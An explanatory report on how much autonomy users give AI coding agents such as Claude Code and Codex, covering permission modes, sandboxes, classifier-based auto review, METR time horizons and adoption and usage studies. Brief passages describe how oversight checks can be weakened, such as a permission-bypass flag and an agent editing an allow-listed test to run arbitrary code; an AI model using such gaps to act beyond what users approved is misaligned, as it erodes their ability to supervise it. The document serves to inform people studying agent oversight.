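# Are AI agents being given more autonomy? Task length, permissions and auto-approval in use

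## From single replies to agents that work for hours

An AI agent is an AI system that repeatedly uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to reach a goal that a person has set. The most heavily used agents of 2026 write software. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads, changes and runs the code, sometimes for hours, before reporting back.

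In 2022 most people knew AI systems only as programs that answered one message at a time. People disagree about how far users have loosened their supervision since then, and why. Users may be giving agents more autonomy every year and may continue to do so. Autonomy may instead be settling at a level users find comfortable, or much of the apparent trend may come from companies changing their products' default settings. Most of the usage data come from the companies that sell the agents, which is a reason to look closely at what each figure counts.

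### The agent loop

A chat model takes in text and returns text. In 2022, someone who asked ChatGPT why a software test was failing got an explanation and perhaps a few lines of code. They then copied the code into a file, ran the test, and pasted the new error message back into the chat.

With an agent, software does that copying and pasting. A program called a harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. The model can reply with a request for a tool, written in a fixed format. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool or someone stops it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines an agent in much this way, as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anthropic's *Measuring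 AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions, whether or not anyone can observe the loop. Anthropic chose the broader definition for a practical reason. When outside customers build agents on its models, the company sees single tool calls and cannot reliably join them into sessions.

The model only proposes actions, and the harness carries them out. When there is a permission prompt, the harness holds the proposed action until the user approves or refuses it. A company or a user can therefore add or remove supervision without changing the model.

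A turn starts with a user's message and ends when the agent finishes its work, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. In a chat, a turn is one reply, but an agent's turn can contain hundreds of passes through the loop.

### From ChatGPT to coding and browser agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within four months programmers had written programs that called its newer model, GPT-4, repeatedly in a loop. In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, which split a goal into steps and worked through them using web searches and files. Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI followed within days. Both drew enormous attention but did rather little useful work, because they tended to repeat steps and lose track of the goal. Auto-GPT already offered the two extremes of today's permission settings. It waited for the user to type "y" before each command unless the user chose the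 "continuous" option, which let it run without approval. Users could also approve the next several commands at once.

Products followed more slowly. The start-up Cognition presented Devin, which it marketed as an AI software engineer, in March 2024, and in October of that year Anthropic gave its Claude models a way to operate a desktop computer through screenshots and clicks. Then 2025 brought most of the names that matter here. OpenAI launched Operator, a browser agent, in January. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February, and OpenAI released Codex as a command-line program in April and as a cloud service in May. In July OpenAI merged Operator's browsing into ChatGPT agent. (Browser agents have confirmation rules of their own, for instance before a purchase.)

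By February 2026, Anthropic was describing multi-agent systems that operated for hours, whereas a year earlier many of the most sophisticated agents had kept to a single conversational thread. By March 2026, OpenAI's Codex documentation, which includes the safety chapter *Agent approvals & security*, also covered "automations". These are recurring tasks that run in the background on a schedule, with nobody present to answer a prompt.

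### The three parts of a mandate

"Autonomy" covers several things that can change separately, so this report uses "mandate" for what a user entrusts to an agent. A mandate has three parts: how broad the goal is, how long the agent may run, and which actions it may take without asking.

An agent's goal can become broader without any change in run time or approvals. A user who writes "fix the failing test" has chosen the problem, while one who writes "find out why customers abandon the checkout page and fix it" has left that choice to the agent. Both users might approve every command by hand, and both runs might take ten minutes.

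An agent can also run for longer without being given more freedom. The same request can take an afternoon in a larger codebase where the tests take twenty minutes to run. A shorter turn can also involve a bigger job. As Anthropic points out, a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and subagents (further agents that the main one starts to share the work) shorten a turn by working in parallel.

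A user can widen the third part with one keystroke, after which the agent no longer waits for approval before it runs a command. The task and its likely duration stay the same, so the change might not appear in a log of turn lengths.

Products tend to bundle the parts of an agent's mandate. Claude Code's automated review, in which a second model checks actions in the user's place, is a permission setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Someone who turns it on to avoid permission prompts therefore gives the agent somewhat more freedom in the other two parts as well, since the agent now settles ambiguities it might have raised with the user. This makes it harder to tell from usage data which part of the mandate a user meant to widen.

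### The permission settings

Seven arrangements cover nearly everything the main coding agents offer. Companies introduced most of the older ones in minor releases, so their dates are approximate.

The most cautious permission setting requires the user to approve actions one at a time. Claude Code had it from its first release in February 2025, and Codex began with a similar "suggest" mode in April. Anthropic now calls the setting Manual. The agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. It can read files in the project without approval.

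Automatic acceptance of file edits relaxes the approval requirement for one class of action. Codex offered it at launch as "auto edit", and Claude Code added it in the spring of 2025. The reasoning is that a programmer can review edits afterwards and undo them, whereas a command may have effects outside the files. However, Claude Code's version also automatically accepts a few file commands, including the one that deletes files, as long as they stay inside the working directory.

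An allow rule lets any command that matches a pattern, such as the project's test command, run without asking the user again. Claude Code had lists of allow rules by April 2025, when Anthropic recommended them in a guide to good practice. Deny rules block matching commands, even in the most permissive mode.

A sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs. The operating system enforces the limit, so the user has less reason to inspect each command beforehand. Codex has had a sandbox since April 2025, and Claude Code since October 2025. In the version OpenAI documented in March 2026, Codex recommends the same default for any folder under version control (a system that records every change and can reverse it). The agent may read, edit and run commands within the project folder, without network access, and must ask before going outside those bounds. OpenAI divides these controls into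 two settings, a sandbox mode that determines what the agent can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask.

In plan mode, a coding agent explores the code and writes out what it intends to do, then waits for the user's approval before editing anything. Claude Code has had this mode since about mid-2025. When users approve a plan, they can choose to keep approving each edit or switch to automated review.

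Some agents also have a bypass mode, which switches off permission checks. Cursor, an AI code editor, had a "YOLO mode" for running commands around the end of 2024, and Claude Code had a "--dangerously-skip-permissions" flag by April 2025. The equivalent flag in Codex removes the sandbox as well as the prompts, and OpenAI marks it "not recommended". In this mode, Claude Code still prompts users before a few actions, such as deleting a whole home directory, although they can turn off that prompt too.

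Automated review is the newest approach. Anthropic introduced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) as a preview for one subscription plan on 24 March 2026, and made it generally available on 10 July. Before a tool call runs, a classifier (a second model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) checks it for things like mass file deletion or leaks of sensitive data. The classifier lets acceptable actions proceed and blocks risky ones, which pushes the agent to look for another way. If the agent keeps getting blocked, the user eventually gets a prompt. Anthropic pitched this as a middle path for people who wanted to start a large task and walk away, and warned that the classifier would let some risky actions through and block some harmless ones. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists a counterpart, Auto-review, among Codex's features.

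For most of this period, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. During 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default instead.

### One task under each setting

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing test and open a pull request". A pull request is a proposal to change a project's shared code. Colleagues can inspect the changes before anyone accepts them.

In a plausible run, the agent reads the relevant files and runs the test, which fails. It edits the code and runs the test again, but it still fails. It makes a second edit, and the third run passes. It then creates a branch (a separate line of changes), commits the edits to it (records them), pushes the branch to the server where the team keeps its code, and opens the pull request. Not counting the reading, that is nine actions: three test runs, two edits and four steps with the version-control system.

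The table counts the stops, assuming that the user approves every prompt, each time for that one action only, and that the test needs no network access.

| Setting | Stops | What the user has to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | 9 | every test run, both edits, branch, commit, push, pull request |
| Automatic acceptance of edits | 7 | every test run, branch, commit, push, pull request |
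| The same, with an allow rule for the test command | 4 | branch, commit, push, pull request |
| Sandbox, with approval for anything outside it (Codex) | 4 | branch, commit, push, pull request |
| Plan approval, then a prompt for each action | 10 | the plan, then all nine actions |
| Plan approval, then automated review | 1 | the plan |
| Automated review | 0 | nothing, unless the classifier keeps blocking |
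| Bypass mode | 0 | nothing |

In the sandbox row, branching and committing need an exception even though they are local operations, because OpenAI keeps the folder where the version-control system stores its records read-only, even inside a project that the agent may otherwise edit. Pushing and opening the pull request need network access. The exact counts depend on how the agent groups its commands. If it combines the commit and the push into one command, the user sees one fewer prompt. The count of ten stops for a plan with manual approval assumes that no classifier vets the commands during planning. Where automated review is available, it handles the first test run by default, which reduces the count to nine.

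Two rows both show four stops, but they protect against different things, which a count of prompts doesn't capture. An allow rule for the test command lets that command run whatever it does. But a test is a program, and the agent can edit it. A user who has approved edits and test runs in advance has in effect approved any code the agent writes into a test, and that code runs with the user's own access to files and network. The sandbox would limit what the same code could reach.

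An agent can run without stopping for approval and still have narrow permissions. Codex lets a user keep the sandbox and forbid all approval requests. The agent then does as much as it can and finishes without opening the pull request, because it can neither commit nor reach the network. In bypass mode the agent also never stops for approval, but it could push to any server for which the user's computer has credentials. Automated review falls between these two. Anthropic says Claude Code's classifier treats the working directory and the servers that the project already used when the session began as trusted, and everything else as external until the user says otherwise.

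In this report, auto-approval means any setting that lets an agent act without the user approving each action. This includes both a sandboxed run with no network access and a run with every check switched off, so a figure for auto-approval can cover sessions with very different levels of risk.

### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have proposed a single scale of autonomy. The best-known one for agents comes from Feng and colleagues, who in 2025 defined five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and offers preferences or expertise when it asks. An approver gets involved only when the agent meets an obstacle or a risky step, and an observer watches and can stop the run. Feng and colleagues treated the level as a design choice, separate from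 the model's capability.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) tested the ladder with three developers in pilot sessions for a survey. They found the options hard and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close human supervision to independent agent work. Three people is a tiny sample, but their difficulty is understandable, because the levels describe moments of work better than they describe people or products. The programmer in the example above is a consultant while reading the plan and close to an observer two minutes later, and a keyboard shortcut can switch a Claude Code session between modes at any time.

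Other scales measure other parts of the mandate, and none of these scales can be converted into another. Osmani's orchestration axis mostly measures breadth. It runs from one agent in one thread, through several agents in separate copies of a project, to a coordinating program that works through a backlog and involves a person only when something fails. Anthropic had Claude rate individual tool calls from 1 to 10, with low scores where the agent seemed to follow explicit instructions and high scores where it seemed to operate independently. Each rating covers only one action and depends on the judgement of Anthropic's own model.

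### Time horizons: what models can do

What agents are able to do is a separate matter from what users let them do, and the standard measure of it comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, for which it has estimates of how long skilled people need. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

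P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives one half, so the 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. Stricter standards give much shorter horizons. With β at 1, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of an hour and a quarter or less.

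METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The values for later models were still higher, at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May.

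METR's "at least" figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. METR warned in its May update that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires enough tasks near that length and enough failures on them. Once a model completes most of the tasks in the suite, the fitted curve goes beyond the data. Extending the trend line through the Mythos Preview figure therefore means guessing about task lengths that METR could not measure.

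A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours. A model may need far less time, or more if its tools are slow and it fails repeatedly. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a METR estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, somewhat below METR's January figure of 320 minutes, and reported that the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Only one turn in a thousand runs longer than that. Anthropic cautioned against comparing the two figures directly. It also concluded that users grant models less autonomy than they can handle. That may well be right, but the ratio of five hours to 42 minutes can't show how large the gap is, because the five-hour figure measures task difficulty rather than elapsed time.

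A time horizon doesn't measure permission either. METR runs its tests with no user to consult and no real-world consequences, and the model may do anything the test environment makes possible. The figure therefore describes performance when no consent is needed, whereas a programmer has to decide whether to consent when an agent is about to push code to a company's server.

### How many developers use agents

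The most quoted adoption figures come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that surveys its users every year. In the 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work: 14% daily, 9% weekly and 8% less often. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reported that the total had reached 59% in a follow-up from late April 2026. Most of the growth was in daily use, which rose to 37%.

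Agent use almost certainly rose, but the size of the jump is uncertain. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports more than 49,000 respondents to the 2025 survey, while the follow-up had 1,100, whom the company describes as developers and working professionals. The share of people who used no AI tools also rose from 14% to 21%, in a year when every other indicator of AI use was rising. It seems unlikely that so many developers gave up AI. More probably, the two surveys reached different mixes of people, which could also explain some of the change in agent use.

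Another part of the change may be relabelling. The share of developers who used only AI tools that were "not autonomous" fell from 37% to 16%. GitHub Copilot, the most used tool in the April survey, began as a program that completed lines of code and gained an agent mode in 2025. A developer could have changed their answer without changing tools, and possibly without changing habits much.

The full 2026 survey, which came out in October, does not settle the matter because Stack Overflow changed the question. Respondents now tick the kinds of AI tool they use, and one box combines coding assistants with agents, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Libnanews' *Developers* reports that 65.9% of the 17,464 people who answered ticked that box, but this figure can't extend the series from 31% to 59% because it includes assistants. Stack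 Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use such tools do so every day. The respondents are also volunteers, whom Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list.

JetBrains, which makes programming software, reported a much higher figure in *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers that it describes as globally representative. According to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地*, a Japanese trade report that cites the survey, 90% used a coding agent at work at least once a week between May and July 2026, and 68% used one daily. Some of the difference from Stack Overflow's 59% must come from JetBrains counting only professional developers, and some from what respondents took "agent" to mean. Traces of agents in public code don't depend on respondents'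 definitions. In a study of how people direct Claude Code, Anthropic noted that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

All of these figures count users or projects, so they count a person who approves every command by hand the same as one who runs five agents in bypass mode. In the April survey that produced the 59%, Stack Overflow also found that 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

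## The case that mandates keep widening

People who think that mandates keep widening look at what users ask agents to do, because counts of users don't show how much each one delegates. OpenAI's economists have made the fullest case. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded discussion from July, chief economist Ronnie Chatterji said that people start to delegate work where they used to ask questions, then delegate longer tasks and several at once, and eventually turn them into daily routines. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls this a change in "the unit of knowledge work", from single exchanges to long delegated tasks.

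Melanie Appleby, a data scientist at OpenAI, gave an example at the same event. Her team reviews business metrics every week, and preparing the update can take a data scientist a day or two. She now asks Codex for the finished update, and it queries the company's data, looks up experiments that might explain a change, and writes a report with charts. Codex can also run the same prompt on a schedule every Thursday morning, so that a draft is waiting when she starts work. She still checks the data and the explanations before sharing anything, but the goal is broader than "write me a query" because Codex now decides which queries to run, and the scheduled version starts with nobody watching.

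The forecast that this will continue depends on a gap between what models can do and what people use them for. Chatterji said the gap was closing very quickly at OpenAI and that other companies were starting to adapt in the same way. He and his co-authors compare agents to electric motors. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old floor plan. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors. The economists think this change may go faster because trying a new way of working with agents costs far less than rebuilding a factory.

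### What the Codex study measured

Their main evidence is a study of Codex usage that OpenAI published on 25 June 2026. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), it came from researchers at OpenAI, Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania. The study used data up to 11 June to compare individuals on free or personal plans, organisational users whose employer provides the account, and OpenAI's own workers. Tokens in the table are the pieces of text that a model writes, each about the length of a short word.

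| | Individuals | Organisational users | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past month, among active users of Codex or ChatGPT | under 1% | about 17% | over 95% |
| Codex's share of all output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Never ran two agents at once in the week to 11 June (Codex users only) | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used a saved workflow ("skill") that week (Codex users only) | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

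Outside OpenAI, a small group of heavy users produces most of the activity. Among engineers with organisational accounts, Codex accounted for 26.8% of the average person's tokens but 88.3% of the group's combined tokens. Trends in Codex usage therefore describe a minority of the people who use OpenAI's products, although the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

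To measure the size of delegated tasks, the researchers had a small model, gpt-5-mini, estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need to complete each request without AI. They told it to exclude waiting time, approvals, software builds and the agent's own running time. The requests came from a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

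In December 2025, 35.4% of active individual users made at least one request worth an hour or more of human work. By May 2026, 70.2% did. For requests worth eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The first message in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work, which suggests that people hand over the main job and then refine the result in smaller steps.

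The researchers also added up how long each person's agents ran in a day. On 11 June the median OpenAI worker's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running almost around the clock, and had grown by nearly 88% since 7 April. It also grew outside OpenAI, by roughly 25% for organisational users and 50% for individuals, from much lower levels. Because these totals combine agents running in parallel, they don't show how long any one agent worked alone. They also include pauses of up to 30 minutes, so an agent that waits 20 minutes for someone to approve a command may count as running the whole time.

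The study's best evidence for a move from single tasks to workflows is the growing use of skills, which are saved instructions for a recurring job. The share of active users who used at least one in a week rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Some skills come preinstalled, however, so someone who generates a picture counts the same as someone who has written down a team's whole reporting procedure. The researchers attribute the growth mainly to plugins, which connect Codex to other software, and to skills that users or their organisations wrote. These self-written skills are much closer to what Chatterji had in mind.

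### Does heavier use explain the long requests?

The eight-hour figure is the most striking number in the study, and it has a weakness. It counts a user as soon as one request in the month crosses the threshold, so people who send more requests have more chances to be counted. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of being very long. Among users who send *n* requests, the share with at least one very long request is

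1 − 0.99^*n*

This comes to 9.6% for users with 10 requests and 39.5% for users with 50, a fourfold increase with no change in anyone's typical request.

It would take a great deal of extra use to explain the whole rise this way, though. Assume that all users are alike and that the chance of a long request stays fixed. If everyone then sends *k* times as many requests, going from 2.1% to 25.6% requires

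(1 − 0.021)^*k* = 1 − 0.256

which gives a *k* of about 14. The same calculation for the one-hour threshold, from 35.4% to 70.2%, gives a *k* of only about 2.8. Both thresholds apply to the same people in the same months, so if heavier use were the whole explanation, one value of *k* should fit both. A 2.8-fold increase in requests would have raised the eight-hour share to less than 6%. Users do differ, of course, but if they all scaled up by the same factor, their differences would push the required *k* above 14.

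So the requests probably got longer, or at least the classifier's estimates of their length did. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, also suggests this. It reports that weekly requests per active business user grew 1.4-fold between April and November, while requests to its largest reasoning models grew 3.5-fold. These figures cover business users in later months, so they can't be used in the calculation above, but a 14-fold rise in requests among individuals in five months would be far larger than either. The most direct test would be to track the share of single requests above eight hours month by month, but the study's breakdown of single requests covers only May 2026.

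A change in who uses Codex could also produce the rise. The number of users grew more than fivefold in half a year, so at most a fifth of June's users can have been active in January, and the December and May samples consist largely of different people. OpenAI launched a desktop app in February, and some of the newcomers may have had bigger jobs from the start. Codex users as a group would then be delegating larger tasks even if no individual had learned to delegate more. This matters for the forecast because a rise that comes from newcomers with big jobs may slow once most such people have joined.

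The December starting point is also uncertain. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports 5 million weekly Codex users in early June, more than six times the number in February. A 0.1% sample of that user base contains a few thousand people, and the December sample must have been several times smaller, so the 2.1% with an eight-hour request may have been only a few dozen people. A jump to a quarter of users is too large to be sampling noise, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact multiple.

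### How good are the time estimates?

The researchers checked their classifier against 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that records how quickly people solve each problem. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, so they separate easy problems from hard ones reasonably well. The estimates tended to be longer than the fastest solvers' times, which the researchers attributed partly to comparing them with very fast people.

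This is weak evidence about eight-hour requests. Codeforces contests usually last two or three hours, and each problem is self-contained, whereas rebuilding a company's billing system requires knowledge of code and habits that an outsider would need days to learn. Nobody has shown how accurate the classifier is on that kind of work. But a constant error would not create a trend by itself. If the classifier always doubled the true time, the eight-hour threshold would really be four hours, and the share of users above it would still have risen.

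An error that changed over time would be more serious. According to OpenAI's footnotes, the model had access to Codex transcripts. If those transcripts included the agent's work as well as the user's request, the same request could have looked bigger when a newer version of Codex wrote more code in response. OpenAI describes the thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

A request for a large job also doesn't show that the agent finished it alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimated how often agents completed tasks for the company's own researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Many of the eight-hour requests in the May sample therefore probably began a long exchange with the user rather than an unattended run.

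### A third of users or half?

People who expect mandates to keep widening treat running several agents at once as part of the same trend because it divides the user's attention. A person with five agents at work can't follow each one closely, even though running them together doesn't widen any one agent's mandate.

In the Codex study, about a third of outside users had two or more agents working at the same time at some point in the week to 11 June, though most of those never had more than two. Among OpenAI workers, 28.6% reached five or more. The study counted agents as working at the same time if their turns ran in separate threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

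Nine days earlier, OpenAI had published a higher figure, saying that roughly 50% of Codex users had more than one task running at some point during the day, up from less than a third in mid-April. It did not explain how it measured this. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), based on a copy that OpenAI shared before publication, gives more than 60%, up from less than half. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* gives the same 50% as the published document. One guess is that OpenAI revised the figure after sharing a draft.

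The share of users who overlap tasks could be half per day but only a third per week because the two figures may have different denominators. With the same denominator, the weekly share would be at least as high as the daily one, since anyone who overlaps tasks on Tuesday has also overlapped them that week. Suppose 100 people use Codex in a given week. Thirty use it every day and always run tasks in parallel, and the other seventy use it on one day each and never do. The weekly share is 30%. On an average day, only ten of the occasional users are active along with the thirty regular users, so the daily share among people active that day is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

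The definitions may also differ. OpenAI's 2 June document refers to "tasks", which could include several jobs within one thread or overlaps shorter than 30 seconds. OpenAI's own staff are far too few among 5 million users to account for the gap.

The study's one-third figure is safer to use because the researchers explained how they counted, but it covers only one week. The claim that parallel work is spreading outside OpenAI depends on the rise since mid-April, which comes from the document that doesn't explain its method. If OpenAI counted the same way both times, parallel work did grow quickly among people active on a given day, though a changing mix of regular and occasional users could account for part of the growth.

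### What people do in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tests a related claim on a different dataset of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work based on its main purpose. Automatic records confirmed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code.

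Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying programs, configuring systems and monitoring them, rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%.

The growth in operating software fits the widening view fairly well, since a mistake during deployment can reach customers at once, whereas a bad edit does no harm until someone runs the code. The decline in fixing is harder to interpret. Newer models may leave fewer bugs to repair, or agents may now find and correct their own mistakes within the same session, so that users no longer need to open a new one. The second explanation would mean that a single request now covers more of the job. The percentages don't show which explanation is right, and since they are shares of a growing total, the number of repair sessions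 may not have fallen at all.

Anthropic also estimated what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace, calibrating the estimates against real job postings. By this measure, the average task became 27% more valuable over the seven months. The increase was about 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. Because value rose within each category, the overall rise can't be just a side effect of people doing less repair work. Anthropic calls the prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

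The 27% rise is compatible with the twelvefold increase in the share of Codex users with an eight-hour request, because the average task can grow slowly while very large tasks, which started out rare, become much more common. Neither study supports the conclusion that ordinary requests grew by a factor close to twelve.

People who think mandates are widening rely on other data from Anthropic as evidence that users let agents take more actions without asking. In that data, the longest turns grew and auto-approval rose with experience. The price of a task and the estimated human hours don't measure which actions users allow. The session study gives them less support on the separate question of who makes the decisions in a session.

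Anthropic's researchers left out non-interactive use, such as scheduled jobs and scripts that call Claude Code, and they say it makes up a substantial share of activity. The Codex running times also exclude batch scripts. These unattended runs may include some of the widest mandates, but without counts of them from two different dates, we can't infer from their omission whether mandates are widening.

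### OpenAI's staff as a preview

Much of the forecast depends on the assumption that other workers will come to use agents as OpenAI's do. The Codex researchers write that usage inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like usage in outside organisations in June 2026. Within months, Codex had replaced ChatGPT as the main tool in every OpenAI department. If other employers follow about half a year later, the table's columns for users outside OpenAI will come to resemble the column for OpenAI.

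Usage inside OpenAI has kept climbing. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the November update, says that by mid-October more than two thirds of the company's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. Agents' combined working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Emberson, at the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted trend lines to the researchers' usage, valued at list prices, and found that it had recently been doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). The median researcher's usage grew more slowly, by 62% between September and October, a rate that would double it in about six weeks.

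But OpenAI is a poor guide to what will happen at a typical company. Its workers know the newest models well and use them for free, and management encouraged the switch with training sessions. The Codex researchers list most of these advantages and say that OpenAI is not representative of a typical organisation. Free usage may be the hardest advantage for other companies to reproduce. According to OpenAI, the median researcher's usage in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Over twenty working days that is $48,000, several times what most employers pay a programmer in a month. Other companies could follow OpenAI only if prices fell a long way or if they got by with much less usage per person. Prices for a given level of capability have fallen quickly in the past, so cost may not stop them, but expecting them to follow within a few months looks optimistic.

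OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the forecast, because longer tasks and more agents use more of what it sells. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, pointed out that every metric in the Codex study comes from the company itself. The 2 June document reports usage and also urges governments to adopt agents and pay for training in their use. The choice of measure is a more realistic worry than invented numbers. A company that wanted to show rapid change would prefer "at least one request over eight hours" to the length of the median request, since the first can rise sharply while the second hardly moves. Invented numbers seem unlikely because the researchers published several results that don't help their employer, including the tiny share of consumers who use Codex and the two thirds of outside users who never run agents in parallel.

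None of the measures shows whether the delegated work was good. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* (2026) makes this point about output tokens, which count text whether or not it is usable. The lack of a quality measure affects the forecast as well as the productivity claims. Users who get poor results from eight-hour requests may go back to smaller ones, but a monthly count of people who tried at least one would still include them.

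## The case that autonomy is settling at a stable level

Growth in long requests is compatible with a different forecast, in which people hand over more and more of the execution (the steps that carry out a task) but keep the direction (choosing what to do and when it is finished). A user with a bigger task might get more work out of each instruction without giving up any more of those choices.

Autonomy may well stay at a stable level because somebody has to tell even a very capable agent what the user wants, which compromises the user's employer would accept, and who will have to answer for the result. A better model makes fewer mistakes when it follows instructions, but that alone doesn't give it this information. An agent can find some of it in a company's documents, so the argument is weaker for routine work than for new projects.

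No single work makes the full case that autonomy is settling at a stable level. The evidence comes from usage data, two surveys of developers, a study of agents that companies have deployed, and a description of one scientific platform. Not all of the researchers conclude that autonomy is settling, and some expect the level to change.

### Who decides what in a Claude Code session

The most direct evidence comes from the same Claude Code study that tracked the changing mix of tasks. Anthropic had a model list every meaningful decision in each session, classify it as planning (such as what to build, how to approach it and when it is finished) or execution (such as which files to edit and which commands to run), and attribute it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

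Suppose a user asks for a button that exports a customer list to a spreadsheet. Deciding whether to include former customers is a planning decision, and deciding which file the code goes into is an execution decision. If the user makes seven of the session's ten planning decisions, the user's planning share is 70%.

Anthropic also found that a typical session had about four turns. Claude took around 10 actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes more than 100. It tended to take more actions when it made more of the decisions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

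The comparison between novices and experts fits the settling view best. In typical novice sessions, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. A model rated each user's expertise in the task, not their job, on a five-level scale based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if she specifies exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. If people who know a task well get the most work out of each instruction, users can delegate more of the execution without giving less direction.

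Much of that gap has other explanations, though. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up in expertise went with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert this comes to

1.09^4 ≈ 1.41

or about 41% more actions, whereas the raw figures of five and 12 differ by 140%.

The decision shares depend on a model's reading of the transcript. Anthropic says its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, and that many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable check. Attribution is presumably hardest when Claude proposes an approach and the user replies "fine". The user has consented to the decision without really making it, so a classifier could reasonably attribute it to either the user or Claude. The averages also leave out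 scheduled and scripted runs, in which nobody is present to make decisions partway through.

Even a perfectly measured share doesn't show how many decisions are left to Claude. In the spreadsheet example, Claude made three of the ten planning decisions. If the next task has thirty planning decisions and the user still makes 70% of them, Claude makes nine. Its share is still 30%, but it now makes three times as many decisions about what to build. The division of labour can therefore stay stable while agents' mandates keep getting broader, so a constant 70% shouldn't much reassure someone who worries about the total number of choices left to agents.

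### The autonomy that developers accept

Usage data show what people did with the tools and settings they had, not what they would want. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where AI should play the biggest role in each kind of work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They emailed 8,000 people and received usable answers from 448. Three language models from different companies then placed 1,535 answers about particular tasks on a five-level scale by majority vote. Two researchers coded a sample by hand and agreed closely with the models.

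At level 1, AI has no part in the task. At level 2 it makes suggestions, and at level 3 it does the work, but the developer must approve it before it takes effect. At level 4 it decides and acts unless the developer vetoes the result, and at level 5 it acts with minimal human involvement. The median answer was level 3, with 74% of answers at or below that level, 10% at level 4 and 16% at level 5. About 8% of answers fell between two levels, and the researchers counted them at the lower one when calculating these percentages, so the true share at or below level 3 could be a few points smaller.

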